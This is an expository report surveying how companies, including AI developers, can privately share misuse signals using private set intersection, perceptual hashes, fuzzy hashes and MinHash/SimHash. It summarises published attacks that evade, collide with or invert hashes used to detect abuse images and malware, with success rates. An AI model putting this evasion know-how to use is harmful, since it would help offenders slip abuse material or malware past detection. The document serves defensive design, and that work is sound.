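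Google had more than 4 billion stolen username and password pairs that it did not want to hand out, and users did not want to send Google their passwords. Thomas and colleagues combined several of the methods above to meet both requirements. Google hashes every stolen pair with Argon2, raises the result to a secret exponent, and sorts the pairs into 65,536 groups by the first two bytes of the original hash. When someone logs in to a website, their browser hashes the username and password in the same way and raises the result to a new exponent of its own. It then sends Google this disguised value and the two bytes that identify the group.

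Google raises the disguised value to its own exponent and returns it with all the stolen pairs in that group. The browser removes its own exponent and checks whether the result is in the group. Google never learns whether there was a match, and the browser gets no useful information about the other pairs.

The two bytes reveal some information about each login. The researchers estimated that the bytes narrow it down to between 357,000 and 476,000 of the world's username and password pairs. They accepted this leak because the browser would otherwise have to download the entire database, which was about 110 gigabytes.

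Password Checkup launched as an extension for Google's Chrome browser on February 5, 2019, and 667,716 people had installed it by March 4. In that first month, it checked 21 million logins and found stolen passwords in 1.5% of them. People changed their passwords after 26% of the warnings. Wright and Mooney (2020) reported in *Protecting Accounts from Credential Stuffing* that Google later announced it was building the feature into Chrome.

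A typical check with the service took 8.5 seconds, about half of it for the slow hash and most of the rest for downloading the group. Every 1,000 checks cost Google about 19 cents. At that price, an AI company could check 100 million customers once for about $19,000. Larger groups would give more privacy, but doubling the group size nearly doubled the cost and the download time.

An AI company that checked only email addresses would get weaker protection than Google's users did. With an estimated 3.9 billion internet users, each group would contain about 60,000 people rather than several hundred thousand username-password pairs. Guessing would also be easier, because a dishonest member of a scheme for sharing misuse signals would have to guess only an email address, while a dishonest user of Password Checkup has to guess the username and password together to learn anything.

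When misuse leaves traces on several services at once, comparing current activity is more useful than sharing a list of past offenders. *Detecting Stuffing of a User’s Credentials at Her Own Accounts* (2020) proposes a system for websites to detect someone trying stolen passwords on the same person's accounts at different sites. Each website tracks suspicious logins, and the sites compare them using a test that does not reveal the passwords. This is closer to the problem of an actor who divides work between AI models, though a stolen password is a much more specific clue than a prompt.

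### What private matching cannot prevent

Private set intersection hides everything except the matches, but a dishonest member can fill its list with guesses to see which ones match, all while following the protocol. Hagen and colleagues point out that private set intersection would not have stopped their tests of messaging apps. They used 25 WhatsApp accounts to check 10% of all US mobile numbers in 34 days, and found 5 million users. On Signal they checked every US mobile number. Four years later, Gegenhuber, Frenzel and colleagues checked more than 100 million numbers an hour without meeting any effective limit (*Hey there! You are using WhatsApp*, 2025).

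A messaging company can at least limit how many numbers each user checks, because an ordinary person has a few hundred contacts and no reason to check millions. A limit is harder to set for a scheme among AI companies, because a member with hundreds of millions of customers might legitimately want to check them all, and the scheme's operator could not tell this from a huge list of guesses. If members checked only accounts they already suspect, the limit could be much lower and there would be fewer false positives, but the scheme would miss offenders who have not yet done anything suspicious on the second service.

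The matches are also personal information. If Company A finds one of its customers on Company B's list, it learns that this person had an account with Company B and that Company B banned the account. Encryption can't hide this, because it is what the companies set out to learn. Someone who guesses a journalist's address and finds it on the list learns the same thing. In some places, even having an account can be dangerous. Hagen and colleagues note that a government that bans a messaging service could use registered phone numbers to find people who disobey.

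Determined offenders can avoid exact matching by using new identifiers, as Alibaba did with disposable email addresses. Old identifiers can also pass to new owners. When Hagen and colleagues obtained free phone numbers for their tests, some still had WhatsApp accounts from previous owners, and the researchers started receiving those people's personal messages. If one of those owners had been a scammer, a shared list of phone numbers would have wrongly flagged the researchers.

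Companies can ignore trivial differences by putting addresses in a standard form before hashing them, but this can create false matches. Password Checkup shortens "maria@gmail.com" to "maria", which does little harm because the password has to match as well. If companies did this with a misuse list, they would mistake people who use the name "maria" at different email providers for the same person. Spelling mistakes and changed surnames need methods that tolerate differences, such as Bloom-filter record linkage.

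### How much companies gain from pooling

Private comparison is useful only if the same offenders appear at several companies. Network security offers some evidence, because organisations have long shared the IP addresses of their attackers. Melis and colleagues studied attacks reported to DShield, a service that collects attack records from volunteers. Using 15 days of data from May 2015 and groups of 70 organisations, they tried to predict which addresses would be used to attack each organisation the next day.

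| Method | Correct predictions | False alarms | Share of predictions that were correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Each organisation uses only its own data | Baseline | Baseline | 18% |
| A central party pools all the data | Up to 99% more | 5 to 50 times the baseline increase | About 8% |
| Similar organisations share data on common attackers | 27% more | 33% more | 19% |

Pooling everything nearly doubled the number of correct predictions but produced so many false alarms that more than nine out of ten predictions were wrong. An address that attacked one organisation often did not attack another. In the more selective method, organisations first used private set intersection to count the attackers they had in common. A central party then grouped organisations with similar attackers, and within each group, pairs of organisations shared details only about addresses both had seen. Missed attacks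 fell by 37%, while the share of predictions that were correct stayed about the same as when organisations worked alone.

This helped even though both organisations already knew the addresses, because they learned when those addresses had been used to attack someone else, which made it easier to predict when they would be used again. For AI companies, too, the match itself may be less useful than what they tell each other afterwards. Two companies could use private matching to learn that they had both noticed the same suspicious account, and then compare what the account did.

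The false-alarm figures probably make pooling look worse than it is, because the researchers counted a prediction as wrong if an address did not attack the next day, even if it was malicious. However, the selective results leave out organisations that had little in common with the others, so they show what pooling can do for well-matched partners. AI companies might be well matched, since several have reported the same distillers, but an email address is a different kind of evidence from an IP address that attacks thousands of networks.

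### The user codes that AI companies already receive

When a business builds an app on an AI company's model, the AI company knows the business but not the people who use the app. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* therefore recommends that businesses attach a code for the user to each request. It suggests hashing the username or email address to avoid sending identifying information. Anthropic's technical documentation says the company may use a similar code, which can be a random identifier or a hash, to help detect abuse. Neither company wants businesses to send names or email addresses directly.

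These codes let an AI company stop one abusive user without cutting off the whole app. In clear cases, OpenAI blocks a code's access to its models. It says it cannot currently unblock an individual code, so a mistaken block could be hard to correct.

Vercel runs a gateway that gives apps access to models from different developers. According to Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*, updated in September 2026, the gateway sends the app's code for the user to whichever company handles the request, even when it switches from one model to another, so OpenAI and Anthropic might hold identical codes for the same person. OpenRouter, another gateway, combines the app's code with other information and hashes the result. Companies could compare these hashed codes only if OpenRouter sent the same one to each of them.

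The documentation describes these codes as a way for each AI company to isolate abuse on its own service, and does not mention companies comparing them. If companies did compare them, the results would depend on how businesses create the codes. A random identifier would match only when the same app used several companies' models. A plain hash of an email address could also match across unrelated apps, but an AI company could recover many of the addresses by hashing guesses, despite the advice to use hashes for privacy.

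The codes are also reliable only if the business that sends them is honest. They could help an ordinary app find one abusive customer, but the studio behind the fake dating profiles controlled its own app and could have sent false ones. A proxy service could also invent a new user for every request.

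## Matching images and video: perceptual hashes

Exact matching works for an email address but fails for most copies of a picture, because even re-saving a photo changes its cryptographic hash. Companies therefore use perceptual hashes, mainly to find known images of child sexual abuse and terrorist propaganda.

### How PDQ reduces a picture to 256 bits

PDQ is a good example because its code is public. Facebook, now Meta, released it in August 2019 together with a method for videos. Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019), in *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, tested both on material from Australian police investigations. PDQ works in four steps:

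1. The software shrinks the picture to at most 512 by 512 pixels and converts it to shades of grey.
2. It blurs the picture and shrinks it again, to 64 by 64 pixels.
3. It applies a discrete cosine transform, which describes the picture as a sum of wave patterns, from broad areas of light and dark to fine detail. Each pattern gets a number for its strength. PDQ keeps 256 numbers, all for broad patterns.
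4. It finds the median of those numbers and writes 1 for each number above it and 0 for the rest.

Suppose there were only four numbers: 9, −4, 2 and −7. Their median is −1, so the hash would be 1010. If compression changed the 2 to a 3, the hash would stay the same. Compression could also move a number very close to the median to the other side of it, which is why copies of the same picture often differ by a few bits.

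PDQ's documentation recommends treating two hashes as a match if their Hamming distance is 31 or less, about 12% of the bits. Hashes of unrelated pictures are more likely to match by accident than random hashes, because many pictures share a simple layout, such as a bright sky above dark ground. Two random hashes would differ at about 128 positions and almost never match. PDQ also gives each picture a quality score based on how much its brightness varies. Pictures with low scores are too plain to match reliably.

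*MONET* (2026), which describes a large collection of images for training AI models, shows how the threshold works in practice. Its developers removed duplicates with a simpler 64-bit hash made in much the same way. At a distance of 2, the matches were visually indistinguishable copies. At 4, they also included copies with slightly different resolution or colours. At greater distances, unrelated images with a similar overall layout started to match. Images still matched after mild compression, resizing or small overlays, but flipping or cropping an image could prevent a match.

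### PhotoDNA and video hashes

PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and Dartmouth College developed in 2009, is more widely used than PDQ but less open, as Microsoft requires users to sign non-disclosure agreements. PhotoDNA hashes are 1,152 bits long, more than four times the length of PDQ's. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues, 2024) reports that outsiders had worked out a likely description of the algorithm by 2014 and that a working copy leaked in 2021.

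The Tech Coalition's *Driving industry impact* reports that, of 57 member companies in 2025, 37 used PhotoDNA, 21 used Safer Hash, 13 used PDQ and 17 had their own systems. Safer Hash comes from Thorn, a US non-profit that develops child-protection technology. Many companies use several types of hash, which helps with sharing because a PDQ hash cannot be compared with a PhotoDNA hash. If a company receives a type it does not use, someone who holds the original image has to compute another hash.

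Videos are harder to match because someone can shorten them, join them together or change their speed. Meta offers two methods. vPDQ hashes individual frames and counts how many similar frames two videos share, so in principle it can recognise a short extract. TMK+PDQF produces a single 256-kilobyte signature for the whole video, about 8,000 times the size of a PDQ hash. Few Tech Coalition members have adopted TMK+PDQF. In 2025, 15 members used Safer Hash for video, 12 used Google's CSAI Match and 10 used PhotoDNA for Video. Thirteen had no video hashing, down from 17 a year earlier. This may help explain why so many of Lantern's hashes were MD5 hashes of videos.

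### Altering an image to escape a match

Researchers test evasion in two ways. In a white-box test, the attacker knows exactly how the hash works, while in a black-box test the attacker can only submit images and see the results. *Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists Hao and colleagues (2021) and Jain, Cretu and de Montjoye (2022) among the researchers who showed that altered images could escape matching while still looking much the same. Jain's team succeeded with 73% of images in a black-box attack on PDQ, but needed up to 8 million queries.

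That is a lot of queries. In *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024) argued that earlier researchers had ignored practical limits such as the number of queries an attacker can make. They attacked 100 images with at most about 5,000 queries each and limited how much the images could change. They also tested a defence that flips a tenth of the hash's bits at random, which makes it harder for an attacker to tell which changes are working. The table gives the best attack's success rate in each case.

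| Hash | Length | Images that escaped | Images that escaped with the defence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PhotoDNA | 1,152 bits | 92% | 27% |
| PDQ | 256 bits | 1% | 0% |
| NeuralHash (Apple) | 96 bits | 28% | 2% |

Madden and colleagues concluded that all three hashes were notably robust, which is hard to reconcile with the 92% for PhotoDNA. They also counted an image as having escaped only if at least 30% of its hash bits had changed. That is about 77 bits for PDQ, but 32 would be enough at PDQ's recommended threshold, so the test probably makes PDQ look safer than it would be in use. The defence of flipping a tenth of PDQ's bits could also use up about 26 of the 31 differences that the threshold allows for ordinary copies.

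Limits on queries are also less realistic for PDQ than for a secret algorithm, because anyone can run PDQ on their own computer as often as they like.

Hashes computed by neural networks do badly when the attacker knows how they work. Sun and colleagues tested eight of them. White-box attacks, which use that knowledge, succeeded 98.6% of the time on average, while black-box attacks, which don't, succeeded 20.6% of the time. Their defence, DualShield, reduced these rates to 11.8% and 1.3%. It makes tiny changes to an image before publication so that later copies are harder to disguise. When someone uploads a picture, DualShield compares many slightly altered versions of the upload and the original, and takes the majority result.

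DualShield suits a photo agency better than a hash-sharing consortium. It requires preparing each image before publication, which a company cannot do with an abuse image because the offender publishes it first. It also needs the original image for comparison, while consortium members receive only the hash. Sun and colleagues can prove that no change below a certain size will defeat the system, but that size is very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing one colour value in one pixel by about 0.3 would reach the limit. An earlier system, CertPHash (2025), offers a similar kind of guarantee but requires companies to adopt a new, specially trained hash.

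So perceptual hashes can catch people who share an image unchanged or re-save it, but a skilled attacker can often evade them. These experiments don't measure how many real offenders try to evade them.

### Making an innocent image match

The best-known dispute about collisions began in August 2021, when Apple announced a plan to check photos that people uploaded to iCloud, its storage service, for known abuse images. Apple would compute hashes with a neural network called NeuralHash and compare them using private set intersection. Within weeks, programmers had extracted NeuralHash from Apple's software and published different images with the same hash.

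Struppek and colleagues studied the weakness more systematically in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2022). Hawkes and colleagues report that Struppek's team could make images escape NeuralHash and make harmless images match chosen hashes. The team also trained software to guess what kind of thing an image showed from its hash alone, and it was right for up to 52% of hashes in some categories.

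Collisions could harm innocent people in two ways. An attacker could send someone a harmless-looking picture whose hash matches that of a banned one, and the recipient's account might be flagged. Or the attacker could alter a banned picture so that its hash matches that of a popular harmless image. If a company added that hash to a shared list, every member's system would flag people who posted the harmless image.

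How easy it is to make a collision depends partly on what researchers count as one. Prokos and colleagues (2023) reported success rates of 83% against PhotoDNA and 100% against PDQ, using hundreds of thousands of queries or more. But according to Madden and colleagues, they counted any hash within 30% of the target. For PDQ, that would include many pairs too far apart to match at the recommended threshold. Madden and colleagues required a distance below 10%, which is close to that threshold, and none of their attacks succeeded. They used far fewer queries, though, so their result shows that collisions are hard to make, but not that they are impossible.

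### What a hash reveals about the picture

NCMEC runs Take It Down, a service for people who fear that someone will share sexual images taken of them before they turned 18. It computes a PDQ hash on the person's own device and sends only the hash to NCMEC, which shares it with participating companies. In 2023 the service received more than 48,000 reports and 89,000 hashes. NCMEC promised users on the service's website that images "cannot be reverse engineered or created from the hash values", which resembles GIFCT's claim that nobody can turn its hashes back into the original content.

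Anish Athalye challenged a similar claim about PhotoDNA in 2021. He trained a neural network on pairs of images and hashes, then used it to produce approximate pictures from hashes alone. Hawkes and colleagues extended the attack to PDQ and NeuralHash. They trained their networks on 1,000 photos of celebrities. Training took about 86 hours on a graphics card from 2015. The reconstructed faces often had roughly the right hair, face shape and background. Reconstructions from PhotoDNA hashes were the best, perhaps because those hashes are the longest.

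Those pictures are better evidence than the similarity scores. When the researchers compared originals and PDQ reconstructions by their PDQ hashes, an average of 54.8% of the bits agreed. The corresponding score for PhotoDNA was 61.3%. Two random strings of bits agree at about half their positions, and two unrelated portraits would probably agree at more, since both have a face in the middle. The PDQ score is therefore weak evidence that the attack recovered much about a particular person, although Hawkes and colleagues argue that even 50% agreement means it has recovered half of the image's features.

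Madden and colleagues tested the attack on handwritten digits, celebrity faces and a more varied set of photos. They had some success with digits and faces, but only from PhotoDNA hashes, and the people in the resulting images were unrecognisable. The attack failed on the varied photos, even after the researchers simplified the task by using black-and-white images. A network trained on faces can already produce a generic face and use the hash to adjust the details. Its training helps much less when the picture could show anything.

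Someone who stole an abuse-image list would be closer to the easier case, because they would know what kind of pictures it contained. Hawkes and colleagues tested only faces, so it is still unclear how much an attacker could recover from the hash of an intimate photo. Anyone who already has an image can also hash it and check whether the hash is on a stolen list. An abusive former partner could find out this way whether someone had reported a photo.

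GIFCT's claim is correct if it means that nobody can recover the exact original, because a short hash cannot contain all the detail in a photograph, but it is too strong if it means that the hash reveals nothing. The risk is smaller for GIFCT than for Take It Down because terrorist groups want their propaganda to be seen, although footage of attacks can show victims. Hawkes and colleagues wrote to NCMEC twice in 2023 and had received no reply when they published their findings.

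The dispute is now mainly about how much a hash reveals. Both studies recovered something from PhotoDNA hashes of faces, but their findings on PDQ conflict. Neither tested whether people who know the person in a photo could recognise the reconstruction, which would be a better measure of the danger to a victim.

Newer designs can bring different privacy problems. *Property-Preserving Hashing for ℓ1-Distance Predicates* (2025) proposes a hash intended to resist deliberately altered images. But comparing two of its hashes may reveal the exact difference between the images, so a company that had one image might be able to work out the other.

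### How companies can limit the damage

Human review is the most direct protection against collisions, because a reviewer can see that a flagged holiday photo is harmless. It does not catch images that escape matching, because reviewers are not shown them. It also lets a stranger see an innocent person's private photo, so frequent false matches would be a privacy problem even if no one lost an account.

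Companies can also keep algorithms and hash lists secret. Keeping a list private makes it harder to reconstruct images from their hashes and prevents offenders from checking which images are on it. Keeping the algorithm secret is less reliable, since PhotoDNA's has leaked, and it isn't an option for PDQ, whose algorithm is public.

If a company uses several types of hash and reviews any image that matches at least one, an attacker has to defeat all of them to evade detection. This produces more false matches, because each hash adds its own. Requiring two hashes to agree makes collisions harder to produce but evasion easier. Sun and colleagues cite attacks that work across different perceptual hashes, so a second hash may add less protection than it seems to.

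Private matching addresses the risk of inversion by hiding the hashes. Ordinary private set intersection finds only identical items, so it would miss a copy whose hash differs by a few bits. *Identifying Harmful Media in End-to-End Encrypted Communication* (Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2021) presents protocols for near matches. With these, an encrypted messaging service could check a user's image against a list without seeing images that don't match, and some versions also hide the list from the user.

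Hawkes and colleagues want services like Take It Down to use private set intersection so that companies learn only the hashes of images they already store. They left the protocol for future work. A large platform may store more than a billion images, while each victim reports only a few, and the researchers knew of no protocol designed for lists of such different sizes with a third party as intermediary.

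Critics of Apple's plan worried mainly that Apple or NCMEC could add other kinds of images to the list, perhaps under pressure from a government, and that users could not check its contents. Apple abandoned the plan despite its encryption, and said in 2023 that it could not implement it without endangering users' security and privacy. Private matching also does not reduce evasion or collisions, because it compares the same hashes.

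### New images from AI models

Hash lists cannot match the new images that AI models make, which limits their value to AI companies. For example, a hash could help find the same fake profile picture on several of the dating apps that Anthropic investigated, but the operators could generate a new face for each app.

Hash matching is more useful for what people upload. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) reports that some users uploaded abuse images and asked the model to describe them. OpenAI compares uploads with hashes from its own child safety team and from Thorn. It also uses a classifier, a model that estimates how likely an image is to show abuse, even if nobody has seen the image before. Experts review what the classifier flags, and OpenAI reports abuse material to NCMEC and bans the account.

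Companies also check the images they use to train models. Runway, which makes video-generation models, says in *Our Approach to Child Safety* that it screens its training data with hashes, classifiers and language models. Thorn sells AI companies a classifier for training data, user inputs and model outputs. Hashes can help catch outputs that reproduce or lightly edit a known image, but companies need classifiers to detect new images.

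Classifiers have spread quickly among AI companies and others. The number of Tech Coalition members using them for images rose from 13 in 2022 to 41 in 2025, and the number using them for video rose from 4 to 32.

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI released a classifier for child sexual abuse material that approved organisations can use for free. NCMEC helped train and test it. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that the classifier can also indicate that an image may be AI-generated. OpenAI estimated that it would flag 48% fewer user uploads than the company's existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive images.

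In early results, reviewers at fal, which hosts image and video models, confirmed that 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags were previously unknown abuse images. At invideo AI, a video-making service, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. These figures measure different things, and the share of correct flags also depends on how common abuse material is on each service. ROOST, which provides free safety software that works with the classifier, notes in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) that results on a test set can look very different from results on real traffic.

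OpenAI also published a model card, which describes the classifier's performance and limitations. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, point to a large racial gap. The classifier detected about 61% of abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 85% to 90% for the other groups. Developers of competing classifiers do not publish such figures, so the researchers could not tell whether those classifiers do better. According to ROOST, OpenAI's classifier is also weaker on images of the youngest children, and OpenAI has not tested it on video.

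Sharing a classifier raises a different privacy question from sharing hashes. A company can check hashes on its own computers, but to use OpenAI's classifier it has to send the images it wants to check, including innocent ones, to OpenAI through its API. OpenAI gives access only to organisations that can review flagged images and report abuse to NCMEC.

Hash matching and classifiers work best together. Once a classifier finds a new abuse image and a reviewer confirms it, the company can report it and add its hash to a list. Other companies can then recognise that image without a classifier. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* directs developers to hash lists, including one from NCMEC for AI-generated material. Such a list can stop an AI-generated image from spreading, but the person who made it can still ask a model for another.

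## Matching altered files and text: fuzzy and locality-sensitive hashes

Fuzzy hashes can match altered copies of a file, such as a malicious program, and locality-sensitive hashes can do the same for text, such as a scam script. The two groups overlap, since TLSH, one of the best-known fuzzy hashes, is also locality-sensitive. Perceptual hashes don't work for either task because they compare what pictures look like.

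### Three ways to describe a file

One simple way to find altered copies of a file is to cut it into 512-byte blocks and compute a cryptographic hash of each block. Changing one byte changes only one block's hash, but inserting a byte at the start shifts every later byte by one place and changes all the hashes.

ssdeep, which Jesse Kornblum released in 2006, avoids this by cutting the file at points that depend on its content. The software moves a window of seven bytes through the file, computes a number at each position, and ends a piece whenever the number hits a preset value. An insertion near the start then changes only a piece or two, because the later cuts still fall at the same points in the content. ssdeep aims for about 64 pieces and turns each into a single character. If a file's hash were KQxAec and someone rewrote the third piece, the new hash might be KQmAec. To compare two hashes,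 ssdeep counts the edits needed to turn one into the other and converts the result to a score from 0 (no similarity) to 100.

ssdeep works well when the changes are few and close together. Small changes throughout a file can alter every character of its hash, and moving sections around also lowers the similarity score. ssdeep cannot compare files of very different sizes, because it adjusts the length of the pieces it hashes to the size of the file.

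sdhash, which appeared in 2010, looks for sequences of 64 bytes that are unlikely to occur in other files. It hashes the most distinctive ones and records them in Bloom filters, which are bit arrays that represent sets. Two files get a high score if their filters have a lot in common. The order of the sequences matters much less than in ssdeep, so sdhash copes better with rearranged content, as *Lempel-Ziv Jaccard Distance, an Effective Alternative to Ssdeep and Sdhash* (2017) notes. Its weakness is that it ignores the less distinctive parts of a file. According to Martín-Pérez, Rodríguez and Breitinger (2021), in *Bringing order to approximate matching*, up to 20% of a file can change without affecting its hash.

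TLSH, which researchers at the security company Trend Micro published in 2013, counts byte patterns in a file. According to *A Practical Attack on the TLSH Similarity Digest Scheme* (Fuchs, Nagy and Buttyán, 2023), the software assigns combinations of three nearby bytes to groups, counts how often each of 128 groups occurs, and ranks the counts. It then uses two bits per group to record which quarter of the ranking the group's count falls in.

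Suppose there were only eight groups, with counts of 3, 9, 14, 2, 7, 20, 5 and 11. The two lowest counts get 00, the next two 01, the next two 10 and the two highest 11, so the hash is 00 10 11 00 01 11 01 10. If an edit raised the 9 to 10, the hash would stay the same. A real TLSH hash also records the file's length and a few other overall features, and is 35 bytes long however large the file is. Comparing two hashes gives a distance, which is close to 0 for nearly identical files and has no fixed maximum.

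TLSH tolerates scattered edits and rearranged sections as long as the overall mix of patterns stays similar. Adding a lot of material changes that mix, even if the original remains intact.

### Where organisations use fuzzy hashes

Thorley (2023) reported in *Advances in Hashing for Counterterrorism* that GIFCT had started to hash attackers' manifestos and branded propaganda in PDF form. GIFCT applies TLSH to the text inside the PDF. This makes sense because two programs can save the same text as files with very different bytes.

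This part of the database held about 200 distinct texts in March 2023, and GIFCT gave the same figure for the end of 2025. GIFCT's current description of the database lists MD5, SHA-256 (another cryptographic hash), PDQ and TMK as examples, but not TLSH, so it is unclear how much members use TLSH. Companies shared no fuzzy hashes through Lantern in 2024.

Fuzzy hashes are much more common in computer security. *Beyond Precision and Recall* attributes ssdeep's popularity to its convenience, since it works on any file, needs little computing power and produces a short line of text. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, designed a system in which organisations give a central service the data for finding similar Windows programs and PDFs, but not the sensitive details. If two organisations turn out to have similar malware, they decide for themselves whether to tell each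 other about the attacks. This resembles the selective sharing of IP addresses that Melis and colleagues tested.

Similarity hashes can also describe network activity. Some malware hides stolen data in its requests to look up domain names. *Improving the Identification of Real-world Malware's DNS Covert Channels* (2025) applies Nilsimsa, a forerunner of TLSH, to those names. Two names that differ by one character get nearly identical hashes.

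Researchers disagree about which method is best, even when nobody is trying to evade detection. *Beyond Precision and Recall* cites one study that found TLSH completely ineffective for comparing programs and another that ranked it among the best methods. Göbel, Uhlig and colleagues (2022), in *FRASHER*, found ssdeep and TLSH of limited use and sdhash ineffective for most file types. They preferred a fourth method, MRSH-v2. Jakobs, Mahr and colleagues (2025), in *Bytewise approximate matching*, note that people often use these methods for tasks on which nobody has tested them thoroughly. An AI company would therefore need to test them on the files it handles.

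### Tests of evasion

Baier and Breitinger (2011), in *Security Aspects of Piecewise Hashing in Computer Forensics*, tested whether someone could alter a file on a blocklist so that ssdeep no longer recognised it. They succeeded with a text file, a PDF and two kinds of image, and the altered versions looked almost the same to a person. One photo grew by 411 bytes, less than 1% of its size. They concluded that ssdeep is reasonable for finding similar files when nobody is trying to hide them, but does not withstand an active adversary. Because they worked with individual files, their results show that evasion is possible but not how often it succeeds.

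In *Using Randomization to Attack Similarity Digests*, Oliver, Forman and Cheng (2014) measured how often edited files escape similarity matching. Their software made up to 500 edits to each of 500 text files and web pages, choosing edits that made the file look less similar to the original. The table shows the share that escaped each method.

| File size in bytes | ssdeep | sdhash | TLSH |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
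| Under 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 20.6% |
| 10,000 to 20,000 | 100% | 100% | 12.7% |
| 20,000 to 40,000 | 100% | 97.2% | 2.8% |
| 40,000 to 80,000 | 100% | 32.9% | 0% |
| Over 80,000 | 96.9% | 0% | 0% |

On average, ssdeep failed after about ten edits or fewer, and a reader would hardly notice many of the most effective edits. In a separate test, the researchers altered the code of 500 web pages without changing how the pages looked in a browser. TLSH still recognised 291 of them, sdhash 16 and ssdeep 11. Small files were the easiest to disguise, which is a problem for matching prompts, most of which are far shorter than 10,000 bytes.

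All three researchers worked for Trend Micro, so they were comparing their own company's method with its rivals. TLSH's good results also depend partly on a generous threshold. Oliver and colleagues compared 1,975 Linux programs with each other, about 1.95 million pairs. At its recommended distance of 100, TLSH matched 35,733 pairs, many of them between unrelated programs, while ssdeep matched 836. They considered a threshold of 52 reliable but used 85 for their evasion tests on programs.

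In a test on three programs, one or two kinds of source code change that didn't affect what the programs did were enough to defeat both ssdeep and sdhash. The largest TLSH distance was 62, which still counts as a match at a threshold of 85. At the more reliable threshold of 52, TLSH would also have missed one of the three programs.

Fuchs and colleagues, who weren't involved in developing TLSH, later found it "rather easy" to exploit. They altered malware for small internet-connected devices without changing the files' size or behavior, yet produced large TLSH distances between the original and altered files. The altered files also got past SIMBIoTA, a detector that looks for similarity to known malware. These results are consistent with the 2014 measurements, because Oliver's team made general edits while Fuchs's team designed its changes to defeat TLSH. But a shared database has to withstand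 offenders who have studied the method.

The best evidence about real offenders in these studies comes from spam. Oliver and colleagues collected 23 groups of related images, 911 in total, that spammers had altered to avoid detection. Some groups were easy, and all three methods detected every image in one of them. In the largest group, which had 389 images, sdhash detected 2.8%, TLSH 1.2% and ssdeep 0.6%. Spammers had combined several kinds of change in the groups where the methods did worst.

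#### Other ways to interfere with matching

Martín-Pérez and colleagues reviewed 13 fuzzy hashes from 2002 to 2019 and described four things an attacker might try to do:

- make two related files look different
- make two unrelated files look similar
- prevent the software from producing a hash
- produce a hash that the software cannot compare with others

They cite an earlier experiment in which researchers made an image match any ssdeep hash they chose. These collisions pose the same risk to innocent users as collisions between perceptual hashes. A missing hash may at least alert a company that a file is unusual, but a low similarity score looks the same as the score of any unrelated file.

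The researchers also described what a more robust hash would need. Every byte of the file should affect the hash, which should preserve the order of the content and grow with the size of the file. It should not require a minimum amount of variety in the file, because an attacker can exploit such requirements. They left the design of such a hash, and practical tests of their list of attacks, for future work.

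### Comparing texts by their words

Two texts can share most of their words even when their files have little in common. MinHash and SimHash, which are locality-sensitive hashes, can compare texts by the words or phrases they contain.

MinHash, which Andrei Broder proposed in 1997, estimates how much two sets overlap. It measures overlap by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of items the sets share divided by the number of distinct items across both. For example, "Please send the money today" and "Please send the money now" each contain four pairs of neighbouring words. They share three pairs and have five distinct pairs between them, so their similarity is 3/5, or 0.6.

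MinHash estimates it without keeping the pairs. For each sentence, the software runs every pair through several hash functions, each of which turns the pair into a number, and keeps only the smallest number from each function. The table uses five functions, with small numbers to make it easier to follow.

| Word pair | Found in | Hash 1 | Hash 2 | Hash 3 | Hash 4 | Hash 5 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
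| please send | Both | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| send the | Both | 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| the money | Both | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| money today | First | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| money now | Second | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| **Smallest, first sentence** | | **1** | **1** | **1** | **2** | **1** |
| **Smallest, second sentence** | | **1** | **2** | **1** | **1** | **1** |

The two rows of smallest numbers are the sentences' MinHash signatures. They agree in three of five places, which gives the correct estimate of 0.6. This works because each of the five pairs is equally likely to get the smallest number, and the signatures agree at a position exactly when the pair with the smallest number there is in both sentences. With only five functions the estimate would often be wrong, so real systems use a hundred or more.

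#### Finding likely matches quickly

Comparing every new text with millions of stored signatures would be slow. Banding reduces the work by dividing each signature into b bands of r numbers and comparing two texts in full only if all the numbers in at least one band agree. If the texts have similarity s, all r numbers in a given band agree with probability sʳ. The probability that no band agrees is (1 − sʳ)ᵇ, so the probability of a full comparison is:

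1 − (1 − sʳ)ᵇ

With 100 numbers in 20 bands of five, the results are:

| Similarity of the texts | Probability of a full comparison |
|---:|---:|
| 0.3 | 0.0475 |
| 0.5 | 0.470 |
| 0.6 | 0.802 |
| 0.8 | 0.9996 |

Banding would therefore almost never miss a text with a similarity of 0.8, and would pick up the two sentences about money roughly 80% of the time. It would also pick up nearly 5% of texts with a similarity of only 0.3. In a database with a million such texts, that means about 47,500 unnecessary comparisons. The full signatures can rule out most of these texts, so the extra matches add computing time rather than false accusations. Using more numbers per band would reduce the unnecessary comparisons but miss more altered copies.

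#### SimHash

SimHash, which Moses Charikar proposed in 2002, turns a text into a string of bits that software can compare by Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two strings differ. It gives each word or other item a fixed list of random-looking positive and negative numbers. It then adds the lists position by position and writes 1 for each positive total and 0 for each negative one. Replacing one item changes the totals a little, but only totals near zero are likely to change sign.

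Turati, Kubicek and colleagues (2023), in *Locality-Sensitive Hashing Does Not Guarantee Privacy!*, give the example of two people who both visited Google and YouTube. One also visited Facebook, and the other Netflix. The five-bit hashes of their browsing histories, 10011 and 10111, differ in one position. Google has used SimHash to find nearly identical web pages.

### What similarity hashes reveal

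A hash that preserves similarity also reveals how similar the original is to other content. Anyone who receives the MinHash signature of a private prompt can compare it with signatures they compute for other texts. They might learn, for example, that the prompt closely resembles a particular legal complaint, without ever seeing the prompt.

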